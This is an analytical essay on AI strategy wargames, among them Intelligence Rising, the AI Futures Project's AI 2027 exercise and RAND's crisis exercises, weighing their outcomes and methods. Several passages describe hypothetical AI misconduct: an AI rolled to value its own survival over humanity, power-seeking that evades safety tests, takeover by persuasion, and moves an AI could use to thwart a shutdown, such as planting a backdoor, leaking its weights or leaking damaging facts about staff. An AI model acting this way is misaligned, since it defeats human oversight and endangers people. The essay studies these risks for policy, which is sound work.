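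In quite a few games, the side behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching RTAI. Many attacks were cyber operations, some were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. War never led to a better outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed researchers and left the survivors rushing to deploy. The facilitators think losing states attacked because they feared for their independence once a rival had RTAI. They now consider agreements that protect each state's autonomy essential to a good outcome.

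That explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that teams attacked to avoid losing the game. The facilitators call the game implicitly zero-sum, and under its victory conditions a team that lets its rival deploy RTAI safely has lost, whereas an attack might still save it. The designers could test this by also letting a government win if it keeps its independence. If the attacks then stopped, fear of losing the game would have been a large part of the cause.

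The facilitators grew more worried about war over AI during these years. They had watched many such wars begin in a game they had built. Levine's old concern about vivid play applies to the people running a game at least as much as to its players.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. For these, the facilitators had an optional rule called the defection check. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it is complying or cheating, and indicates how easy cheating would be, given the effort the parties have put into verification. Usually at least one party cheated, most often a team with a lot of research capacity. Players were free to answer either way, but the rule made even teams that had never thought of breaking the treaty consider it, near the end of the game, when they had the least to lose by defecting.

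"Usually at least one" may also make cheating sound more common than it was. If four parties sign a treaty and each has an 84% chance of keeping it, all four keep it in about half of the games (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). A treaty could fail in the other half even though most players honour it. To tell widespread cheating from occasional cheating, a reader would need to know how many parties defected in each game.

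Taiwan came up often. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against the island mainly out of concern over chips, and its forces seized the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. American companies fell back a long way, but AI progress slowed rather than stopping, and the facilitators describe Taiwan as important but not decisive. The rules didn't require the Chinese team to invade, although anyone who follows the news could have thought of it. One participant made a less predictable contribution by asking the designers to model computing resources separately, which they then did. This is a small example of what Schelling had in mind, since a player saw a gap in the design that the designers had missed.

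The clearest pattern that the rules didn't produce was cooperation between the Chinese government and its technology company. The facilitators introduced them as separate teams, and nobody told them to work together, but the players typically spent most of the game around one table, planning their actions jointly. American government teams had to spend their early turns persuading companies to cooperate, often by offering concessions such as lighter regulation.

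The merger shows how these players picture China, which may or may not match how Chinese companies deal with their government. It also affected other results, because two teams that act as one have four policy actions, a shared pool of talent and no dispute over who pays for safety. The facilitators report that China was generally better than the United States at coordinating internally on safe RTAI, and that the games China won often also had a low risk of misalignment. They have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. But judging by the client list, few if any players in these games had experience of the Chinese government. The facilitators themselves doubt whether players who portray an actor confidently also do so accurately.

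In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators suggest this might reflect the players' own beliefs or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. The first explanation seems more likely, given who was playing.

Games went better when states coordinated, and when the teams paused before reaching AGI or its equivalent in AI services. The rules can account for much of this benefit, because a pause gives teams more turns for safety research, which helps with the safety roll, and cooperation means fewer attacks and fewer rival deployments. Avin and colleagues reported that in the first games with structured rules, players reached agreements more easily when they began early, were already inclined to cooperate, or recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion. The facilitators of the later games add that pausing is perhaps less realistic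 than players' other actions.

### Zero delays in about forty games

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns. Teams close to deployment had reason to doubt that RTAI was safe, and in almost all of the games the facilitator explicitly offered them the chance to wait. The pauses that improved some games came earlier, before anyone could build RTAI.

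A simple calculation shows how much a run of zeros can establish. Let *p* be the chance that a team offered the choice would delay. If the games are independent, the chance of seeing no delay in 40 of them is

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰.

The probability of 40 games without a delay is 5% when *p* is about 7.2%. It would be lower if the true rate were any higher, so 7.2% is the 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of games, which gives 3/40, or 7.5%. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

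The figure of 40 is a guess at what "almost all" of 43 means, and the bound depends on how many games really count.

| Games counted | Reason for the number | 95% upper bound on delays |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Every team had the choice | 6.7% |
| 40 | A reading of "almost all" | 7.2% |
| 20 | The games resemble each other so much that they carry half the information | 13.9% |
| 17 | Only games with a record form count | 16.2% |

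The third row matters because the games weren't really independent. The same three people ran them, under much the same rules, for overlapping circles of players. Nobody knows how much information this removes, so the half used in that row is only an illustration. The last row seems too strict in discarding every game without a form, because a facilitator would probably remember a team that gave up a chance of victory for safety. A bound of about 7% to 14% is reasonable for games like these.

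This bound applies to players of the game, not to an AI company or a government. It accounts only for luck in which games happened to take place. With 4,000 more games of the same kind and still no delay, it would fall below 0.1%, but it would still describe players who had spent an afternoon on the problem and were in no danger from the outcome. They could win by deploying safely, and the rules didn't reward waiting. A real chief executive might have months to decide, colleagues threatening to resign, and a family at risk. The same executive might also face pressure from investors and a rival a few weeks behind, which the players could only imagine. These differences could make delay more or less likely, and playing more games would not show which.

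Even among games, the bound applies only to similar ones. Teams might delay at a quite different rate if they could win by keeping an unsafe system switched off, or if the facilitator offered the choice two turns before the end.

Still, the result deserves some weight because the players' backgrounds would suggest the opposite. Many of them knew about AI safety and argued for it in character. If their personal views had decided the matter, some teams should have waited. The pressure at that point in the game, whether from rivals, the victory conditions or curiosity about the dice, was evidently strong enough to override those views. A facilitator could learn a good deal about the source of that pressure by asking each team for its reasons as soon as it refused to wait.

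### The missing evaluation and the policy tree

Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, so its effect on players matters as much as what they do in it. The facilitators talked to players during and just after the games, and their impression was that players' beliefs could change considerably. Many seemed to leave less sure of how AI would develop and more aware of the importance of cybersecurity and compute. Players often seemed to resist the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to control the future, even though the East India Company offers a partial precedent.

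Researchers have been working on better evidence for some time. CSER mentions surveys of participants before and after play, and promises publications "shortly". In their 2025 study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that research using surveys and interviews is still under way. No such evaluation seems to have been published by December 2026.

Surveys would show whether players changed their minds, but not whether their new beliefs were more accurate. A player might leave more worried about stolen model weights because thefts are common in the game. That player has learned something if thefts are common because real AI companies are easy to rob, but has been misled if they are common because the victory conditions reward them.

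Other organisations have since adopted the approach. Google DeepMind drew on Intelligence Rising when it set out to co-design a game about AI in science. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) lists a June 2026 session on *Science 2030*, a role-playing simulation of the next five years of AI in science. The speakers came from Google DeepMind, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising.

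The most useful evidence may come from games already played with the "policy tree", a feature the designers added in 2023 that draws on recent research into governing the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left these games out of their study, and no results from them appear to be public. Comparing the two versions would help explain why government teams were so slow to regulate. If teams with the policy tree regulated earlier, the players in the 43 games were probably slow because they lacked ideas and had only half an hour to devise a law. If teams still reacted late with good policies in front of them, the limit of two actions or the competition between teams is the likelier cause. The designers could then allow a third action and see whether teams use it on AI.

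## Players' and organisers' accounts: the AI Futures Project's exercises

The designers of Intelligence Rising published enough of their rules for a reader to work out which patterns came from the rules and which from the players. That is much harder for the other well-known AI wargame, the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise set in the world of *AI 2027*. The organisers have published only a short description, and most of what else outsiders know comes from players who wrote about it. These accounts can't show how often anything happens, but a few explain how and why a particular game changed course, which a summary of what happens in "most games" leaves out.

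### A start in April 2027

The AI Futures Project says its exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, but one player who commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* (2026) remembered it taking more than six hours. The roles vary between games and have included the US president and chief of staff, the Chinese government, the heads of leading AI companies, Europe, NATO and America's other allies, the AI safety community, and the AI itself.

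Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played in one of the AI Futures Project's games in 2025 with about a dozen people around a conference table. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, and the AI became more capable at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts. A turn of Intelligence Rising takes about as long but covers two years, so players of the AI Futures exercise make decisions in much finer detail.

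Play begins after China has stolen the American company's superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers, and AI is speeding up research on both sides. The organisers start there for three reasons. They think major government intervention is unlikely before somebody builds an automated research engineer, they doubt any AI company will soon be secure enough to stop Chinese spies, and they see the race tightening. They think "major governments will consider extreme moves" after April 2027, and they want other people to take over from that point.

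This starting point rules out the easiest options. The player acting as president cannot pay for better security in 2026 because the theft has already happened when play begins. The exercise also cannot test the project's own plan for a pause before either country has a superhuman coder.

The organisers have changed the scenario's dates before. In November 2024, before publishing *AI 2027*, they ran a version in which AI progress took off in 2026. A group that adapted the exercise for animal welfare in September 2025 set the start of its scenario in January 2029. The year probably matters less to the players than how long they have before superintelligence arrives, which was only about nine months in one recent variant.

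### Dice for the AI's goals

Adler, who played the AI, began by rolling dice to determine its goals. The organisers think that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the dice determine how well the developers in the game have succeeded. The roll gave Adler's AI fairly decent values, except that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. In another game, the AI player drew from a range of goals that included aligned and misaligned ones and combinations of the two.

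Because of the dice, the people playing the company can be as ignorant of the AI's goals as real executives would be, whereas *AI 2027* had to be written by people who knew its AI's goals. In one session, the AI sought power eagerly but stayed within some ethical limits. The American companies tested it for safety and found nothing wrong, because they mostly looked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would never have committed. Real safety tests might miss such an AI for the same reason, which is a useful hypothesis that researchers can check without playing another game. One player in that session doubted that good tests for power-seeking exist, because it is hard to build a realistic situation in which a model could seize power.

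The dice also make endings hard to interpret. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes playing the November 2024 version at a conference in Berkeley. He played OpenAI and tried to act as he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would. He gave the company's alignment team roughly what it insisted on and no more. His side once took its worries about alignment to the president, whose player was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. He later lost a power struggle over a combined national AI project because of a die roll, and had to continue as Elon Musk. Near the end the players agreed on a pause, which he thought too loose to work.

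The game nevertheless ended well. Mowshowitz credits the first die roll, which had given the AI something close to true morality as its goal. He thinks the same decisions would have ended badly with a misaligned AI, which he considered far more likely.

A little arithmetic shows how much the dice could matter. Let *q* be the chance that the roll produces an aligned AI, *a* the chance of a good ending if it does, and *b* the chance of a good ending if it doesn't. Then

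P(good ending) = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

The organisers haven't published the odds in the table they use to decide whether the AI is aligned, so readers could learn little about the players' decisions from the share of games that ended well. Suppose that players reach a good ending 80% of the time with an aligned AI and 10% of the time with a misaligned one. If a quarter of AIs are aligned, 27.5% of games end well. If half are aligned, 45% do, even though the players' decisions are no better.

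What players do before they know the roll is better evidence. Mowshowitz was struck most by how strongly everyone felt drawn to hand decisions over to the AIs. The AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned, without manipulating anybody, because each player expected to lose to whichever rival delegated first. Mowshowitz had thought about AI risk for years, but he wrote that the pull was stronger than he had realised. This suggests that playing through the situation taught him something, even though an author could describe it in a paragraph.

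He and players in other sessions also found that much depended on when the AI became superhumanly persuasive. In one game, a takeover by persuasion began while the AI was very persuasive but not yet superhuman. By then every important person needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs exploited each quarrel among the humans. A player in that session warned that an AI might follow its written specification faithfully and still persuade people to rewrite it to suit the AI's own values, but wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. In a game the organisers or the facilitator decide how persuasive the AI is, so a takeover by persuasion partly reflects their opinion about the technology.

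### More than thirty games, without a table

The AI Futures Project reports having run its exercise more than 30 times. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and in a few cases the fighting escalates into a third world war. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not others, and governments sometimes fail to pay attention and cede power to the leading company. *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, an episode of the Win-Win podcast with Kokotajlo, is billed as explaining why so many of the games end with one person taking over the world.

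The organisers have given three different counts of their exercises. In its credits, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) mentions more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of different people, but its introduction puts the number at approximately 25. The undated description of the exercise gives a figure of more than 30. These counts are compatible if the project kept running games while it wrote. The size of the groups also favours the higher counts, because a full game seats 14 people, so 13 games would seat only 182 and it would take at least 15 to seat 200.

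The project has not published a table of outcomes. Without one, a reader can't tell whether "a few cases" of world war means two or six. The project also changed the exercise over time, so wars might have been more common in some versions than in others. A useful table would give the date and version of each game, the AI's goals, who the players were, whether anyone agreed on a pause, and how the game ended. Even 30 rows would let outsiders see whether good endings came from the players' decisions or from lucky dice rolls. Mowshowitz, for example, was told that the one game with players from national security had been rather hopeful in key ways, and wanted to know whether that would happen again.

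One exchange about *AI 2027* shows the limits of this record. In the scenario's slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers that its AI system Agent-4 is misaligned and cuts off the shared memory between its copies. A reader asked why Agent-4, which handled the company's cybersecurity and could have anticipated this, hadn't prepared for it. It might have planted a backdoor in the network, deniably let a competitor steal its weights, or leaked damaging facts about the staff who wanted to stop it. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection the team had received. He thought some of the moves would have been risky for Agent-4, but admitted that none had happened in the project's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

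That counts somewhat against Schelling's hope that an opponent will find what an author overlooks. Many people had by then played an AI that wanted to win, but one reader thought of three moves they hadn't made. The reader had a finished text and no time limit, whereas the players had to invent an AI's plans in half-hour rounds. Exercises and critical readers evidently catch different gaps, and a critical reader requires far fewer resources.

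### A shutdown that came too late

A game in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*, followed a path that appears in neither of the scenario's two endings. Its players included well-known AI thinkers and prominent people from inside and outside government. The AI went rogue so openly that one player called it the biggest warning they could have hoped for. The players took it seriously, cooperated across borders and unplugged all the servers. Doing this properly took a few months of game time, and by then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a handful of computers elsewhere. In the discussion at the end, most players agreed that they had probably lost.

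The Washington players faced the kind of frightening but survivable accident that many people who work on AI risk hope would bring governments together. They reacted about as strongly as anyone could ask, but still expected to lose because they were slow. For policymakers, this result suggests preparing the shutdown in advance, with a list of large data centres, legal authority to close them and an agreement about who gives the order.

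Even a well-prepared shutdown would be hard to finish. If the AI could run at any of 10,000 sites and inspectors cleared half of the remaining sites every month, they would clear 87.5% in three months, which would look like success. But one site would still be left after 13 months, and an AI that needs only one place to hide could still be running there.

The players' conclusion that they had lost is less secure, because nobody played out what came next. They judged that a hidden superintelligence could probably outmanoeuvre everyone else through hacking, manipulation or something people would never think of. They may be right if such a system remains brilliant on a few machines. But if its abilities depend on running thousands of copies in large data centres, the shutdown would have removed most of those abilities, and investigators would be hunting a much weaker system. How much computing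 power a dangerous AI needs is a technical question that the players' agreement does not settle.

One player later suggested that the humans also lost because, by unplugging everything, they had switched off any AI that might have competed with the rogue. They then behaved as if they had unlimited time to build safer systems. Keeping some trusted AIs running might have helped, but people would have to be confident that those AIs deserved trust and give them enough freedom to fight at superhuman speed. The player was uneasy about this remedy because it could mean racing to hand over power to AI in order to defend against AI.

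### Two games about a pause

One person played in two variants of the exercise and later compared them. The first resembled "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement to delay superintelligence. The organisers made the American leadership much more worried about AI, and more competent, than they expect it to be. The United States led an agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

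In the second variant, "Optimal China", the organisers made China the worried and competent actor instead. Its leaders regarded both human extinction and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected they would in reality. China tried to get a pause but failed, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributed the difference to what each country could do if talks collapsed. The United States had more compute and more influence abroad. Without a deal, it could expect to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so in the first game China was glad to accept almost any offer that gave it a share of the future. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal in that game, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. In the second game China asked for a deal, but it had little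 to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't want to stop.

A simple bargaining model shows how much this explanation can account for. Suppose people have a 70% chance of keeping control of AI after a race and a 95% chance after a pause. If they keep control after a race, the United States gets 90% of the benefits and China gets 10%. Under a pause, the two countries negotiate the American share, *x*.

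| | Value of racing | Value of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 0.95*x* |
| China | 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 | 0.95(1 − *x*) |

The United States gains from a pause if its share of the benefits is above 66%, and China gains as long as the American share stays below 93%. On these numbers, China does have something to offer, because it can give up a large part of the benefits. If the American government put its chance of keeping control after a race at only 40%, it would accept any share above 38%. If it put that chance at 98%, it would demand 92.8%, but China would rather race than let the American share exceed 92.6%, so no bargain would be possible.

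American beliefs about the risk may therefore have mattered at least as much as American power. This is consistent with the player's account, which describes China's position as difficult if the United States and its leading company don't care about a takeover. China's instructions were a further obstacle, because a China that finds American dominance unacceptable might refuse a split that gave the United States two-thirds of everything. Even a generous split requires each side to believe that the other will still honour it once superintelligence exists.

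Kokotajlo replied that the Chinese team could have been bolder. He agreed that its situation was rough, but he wanted to try again to see whether China could win by pushing much harder for a deal early. The game left little time for this because it began about nine months before superintelligence. If each round covered three months, China had three rounds to find allies, make threats and negotiate a treaty. Starting the game earlier might have changed the outcome as much as bolder play.

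The two games are best read as an informal comparison. They resemble what Elizabeth Bartels calls an alternative conditions game, but the groups of players differed, and the AI's goals, the facilitator's rulings and the time available may have differed too. Because the second game followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who else was present, the player didn't name the others or disclose their own role. Readers can't tell whether the view of China's weakness comes from someone who played China and lost, someone on the American side who refused to deal, or a bystander.

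Luck alone could also explain the results. If humans had a 50% chance of winning either variant, they would win the first and lose the second one time in four. Five wins in the first and five losses in the second would be far more convincing, because at the same odds that would happen about once in a thousand attempts. The organisers could have the same people play both variants in different orders and keep the AI's goals fixed. They could also add a third variant with a worried China and a moderately worried United States, which would help separate the effects of American fear and American strength.

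The second game produced other ideas that don't depend on who won. At one point, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and a large part of the world's compute. Taiwan then became more important, because a month of its chip output was a larger fraction of what remained. Suppose a month's output normally adds 3% to the world's stock. If strikes destroy 80% of the stock, the same output adds 15%. A state that bombs data centres to slow its rival therefore raises the value of seizing or destroying Taiwan's factories. A specialist could have worked this out in advance, but people tend to think about attacks on data centres and the defence of Taiwan separately.

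The players also found that control of an AI could depend on physical access to computers. During a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who was sitting at the computers and could write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The AI in this game tried to follow its specification, which ranked principles such as human rights first and obedience to the system prompt second, so whoever wrote the prompt commanded a very large workforce. Copies with different prompts frequently came into conflict. Kokotajlo estimated that the five largest AI factions held about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people, and that one company's AIs at one point made up slightly more than half of the AI population. A story with a single AI character, or a game in which the AI player has only one set of goals, would leave out these conflicts.

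### From games to scenario and back

The early exercises could influence *AI 2027* at many points because its authors wrote it one period at a time, then threw away the first complete version and began again. They weren't aiming for any particular ending. They finished the race ending first, then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. Later exercises used the story as their starting point.

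The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It again draws on tabletop exercises, along with conversations with companies and officials, and includes an agreement between the United States and China in 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the plan as a recommendation but intend the effects that follow from it as predictions. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

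The game that resembled Plan A made a similar assumption by giving the players a cautious and capable American government. Both the scenario and the game can help show what would happen after such a government took office, for example whether China would accept its terms, but neither is evidence that one will take office. If the project cites the game in support of the plan, readers should remember that the organisers assumed the least likely step.

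Borrowing between the story and the games is a good way to improve the story. If players keep finding the same flaw in it, the writers can fix it and see what the next group does. But the same team chose the pace of progress, the leading actors, the theft and the odds of alignment, so the story and the games may share the team's mistakes. Some players had presumably also read *AI 2027* and knew how the scenario was supposed to go.

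A reckless race in a game could result from real incentives or from the organisers' assumptions. If either cause would produce a race in nine games out of ten, a race is no evidence for one over the other, and thirty more games with the same result would not help. A game that other people designed from other assumptions could be more informative. Races might still develop in nine out of ten of the new games if real incentives were the cause, but in only four out of ten if the original organisers' assumptions were. Each race would then favour the explanation from incentives by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or a bit more than two to one.

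For the same reason, a game that departs from *AI 2027* deserves more attention than one that agrees with it. The Washington players began in a world taken from the scenario and reached a failed shutdown that isn't in it. The shared starting state can't explain that difference, but the players' choices, the dice or the facilitator might.

### The format in other hands

Sentient Futures, which tries to make the future better for all sentient beings, most of which are animals, adapted the *AI 2027* exercise into its *AGI × Animals Wargame*. It ran the original exercise once to learn the mechanics, then tried a version about animal welfare at a conference. In September 2025 it ran a revised version in Warsaw for 19 leaders of the animal movement.

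The Warsaw game lasted three hours and had four rounds. Its scenario began in January 2029, with J. D. Vance's administration in power in the United States. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. Players, mostly in pairs, represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, donors and the media. The organisers announced after the second round that American companies had built AGI, so the players didn't decide when it arrived.

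These roles produced moves that would be rare in an ordinary AI wargame. When the European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. The American government banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, and the domestic industry never recovered. AI employees who sympathised with animals became extremely rich and gave hundreds of millions of dollars to the movement. Then the government, under pressure from meat producers, withdrew the tax-exempt status of some animal groups, and major donors stopped funding the more radical organisations. China's government later proposed eating more chicken because chickens need less feed, but people attached to pork resisted. Some advocates wondered whether to defend pork, since producing the same amount of meat from chickens means farming many more animals.

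In one sequence, vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and at first they succeeded. After AGI was announced, the company no longer needed them, and the US government ordered it to fire them. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so any restraint that AI researchers' consciences place on their companies should weaken as AI takes over the research. This loss of bargaining power follows from the technology, though whether governments would order such dismissals is guesswork.

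A short-lived pause in AI development collapsed, and the game ended with China stockpiling food for war. One participant found it striking that both animal welfare games had ended in escalation between the United States and China, with animals pushed aside. This is fairly weak as independent confirmation of the project's own games, because Sentient Futures started from the project's exercise, kept the rivalry between the two countries at its centre, and thanked Eli Lifland and Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project for helping to develop or run it. A game that started with an alliance between Washington and Beijing, or with a leading company in Europe, would be a stronger test.

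The participants also found that their movement's mass campaigns had no time to work before the game's next crisis, and that arguments about food security beat arguments about welfare whenever prices rose or war came closer. One participant thought that the animal organisations had been badly underprepared and that nobody had worked out a proper strategy beforehand. Sentient Futures draws fairly firm advice from this, such as forming relationships with AI companies early, but acknowledges that the game was only as good as the players' ability to model their characters. Next time it would require more actions to concern animals instead of the AI race. That would produce more ideas about animals, but would also remove the chance to see whether governments forget about them.

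Sentient Futures published its starting scenario, player cards, instructions, slides and feedback form, so other groups can repeat its game and compare results. The AI Futures Project asks people who want to run its exercise to fill in a form. When the project advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, one commenter complained that its public summary contained "precious little mechanical information". Another reader was still asking for the rules in 2026.

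The lack of written rules also affects the players. The player who remembered a game of more than six hours had since played *The Endgame*, a different AI wargame that lasted an hour and a half, and thought they had learned about as much from it. In both games they wished they could trust the response to a creative strategy, but the result depended on what the game master could decide on the spot. Contrary Research has tried to avoid dice by having an AI game master process every team's moves at once in its five-team game, which is also set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*. It promises that outcomes depend on strategy and negotiation, not luck. But players still have to accept the game master's assumptions about the world, and a language model's assumptions may be no easier to inspect than a person's.

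The AI Futures Project planned an online version that would use language models for the other characters, so that one person could play without a facilitator. The team hoped eventually to reach millions of people, mainly to teach them how fast AI progress might unfold. The software could also record every decision, the AI's goals and the ending. The project could start thousands of games from the same position and change only one thing, such as which country is worried about AI. The results would depend, however, on how closely a language model's choices resemble those of a president or a chief executive.

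## After-action reports: RAND's crisis exercises with officials and experts

RAND, where Schelling and Levine argued about crisis games, now runs a series of exercises about AGI. Each group faces a prepared crisis, and RAND publishes after-action reports in which the organisers describe what players did and what they themselves conclude. Outsiders can therefore check more about these exercises than about the AI Futures Project's. Some of the players have also held the kind of post they play. However, players have almost no influence on how the story unfolds.

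The method dates from the early 1990s. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force in which teams had to respond to the use of nuclear weapons against the United States, its allies or other countries. In 1995 RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks, as *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has adapted it for AI and runs the exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential.

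### A two-hour meeting

The usual "Day After AGI" exercise simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of departments and agencies prepare advice for the president. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 players take the committee's seats, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate any real office-holder.

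An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's, and answers questions. The players work out what the crisis means for national security and discuss options from their "staffs", which RAND's designers wrote. They then recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the expert returns with more news, usually bad, and the group discusses what to do now. Finally, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first answer. Some groups also "backcast", or discuss what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.

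RAND writes both turns before the session, so the news in the second doesn't depend on what the players recommended in the first. Suppose a group blames China for an attack and recommends sending warships to the Taiwan Strait. A week later in the story, the players learn that rogue AI was responsible, but they don't see what sending the warships would have led to. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator would have decided how China reacted, and the players might now be dealing with a naval standoff as well as the AI.

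This makes the exercise a borderline wargame, since NATO's definition requires players to respond to the consequences of their decisions. It is closest to what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game. Schelling wouldn't have called it a game, because all the players are on the same side.

The fixed story does let RAND compare groups' answers, because every group gets nearly the same facts at the same point. Two groups playing the AI Futures Project's exercise may be in quite different worlds after half an hour, so their third rounds would be much harder to compare. RAND's design lets participants study one decision closely and then revisit it with new information, but it doesn't generate long branches. Fifty runs of one RAND scenario would all follow the same storyline, whereas *AI 2027* has two endings.

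RAND concentrates on the decision because its researchers expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and incidents. They think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance. In each discussion, the researchers therefore look for the judgments players have to make, the capabilities players wish they had, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, that players find missing. The sessions take only two hours and need no preparation, so the team can repeat them with many audiences.

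By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had run its exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at 13 or 14 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, an undated page, now gives the total only as "hundreds". RAND's reports on a race with China, rogue AI, an engineered virus and economic disruption cover 46 runs in all, less than a quarter of the total if "hundreds" means at least 200.

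### Race China or make a deal

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about who reaches AGI first. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

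The players had to judge whether to believe either claim. They debated what was holding American companies back, often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed most about what the United States would lose if China built AGI first. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's programme or speed up America's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

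The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a durable advantage. A simple calculation shows how far such an assessment could settle their argument. Suppose that speeding up American development lowers the chance that China comes first from 50% to 30%, but raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control over AI, from 5% to 10%. Let *p* be the chance that coming first brings a lasting advantage, *L* the harm to the United States if China gains that advantage, and *C* the harm from a catastrophe. If coming second does no harm when the advantage doesn't last, speeding up is worthwhile when

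0.20 × *p* × *L* > 0.05 × *C*, or *p* × (*L*/*C*) > 0.25.

An official who considers a lasting Chinese advantage half as bad as a catastrophe should favour speeding up if *p* is above 50%, so a good assessment could easily change that official's mind. For an official who considers it only a fifth as bad, *p* would have to exceed 125%, which is impossible. No intelligence about the durability of the advantage would persuade this second official to race, because the two officials disagree about how bad the outcomes are.

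Most of the priorities Predd and colleagues report would be useful to both camps. The players wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it. Girven lists similar themes from the six runs: credible technical verification, ways to deal with AI companies, rapid threat analysis and the ability to act quickly. A president could use all of these either to race or to negotiate. The players agreed on these priorities but were divided over which course to take, the question the president would most need answered.

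### An attack of unknown origin

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories.

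Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. They published a breakdown of the players, which few organisers of AI wargames do. The totals in the last row are simple sums.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
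| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those took part in the fourth run. The former officials included deputy secretaries, and RAND invited current officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. In the third run, one current or former staff member played alongside eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The exercises are better described as discussions among policy researchers, with one session for officials, than as a test of how the US government would behave.

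The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks. Players pointed out that these responses were incompatible, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

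They therefore also looked for steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Once they knew AI agents were to blame, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might already be almost impossible. All four groups considered cooperation with China vital and wanted to open a back channel on rogue AI before any crisis.

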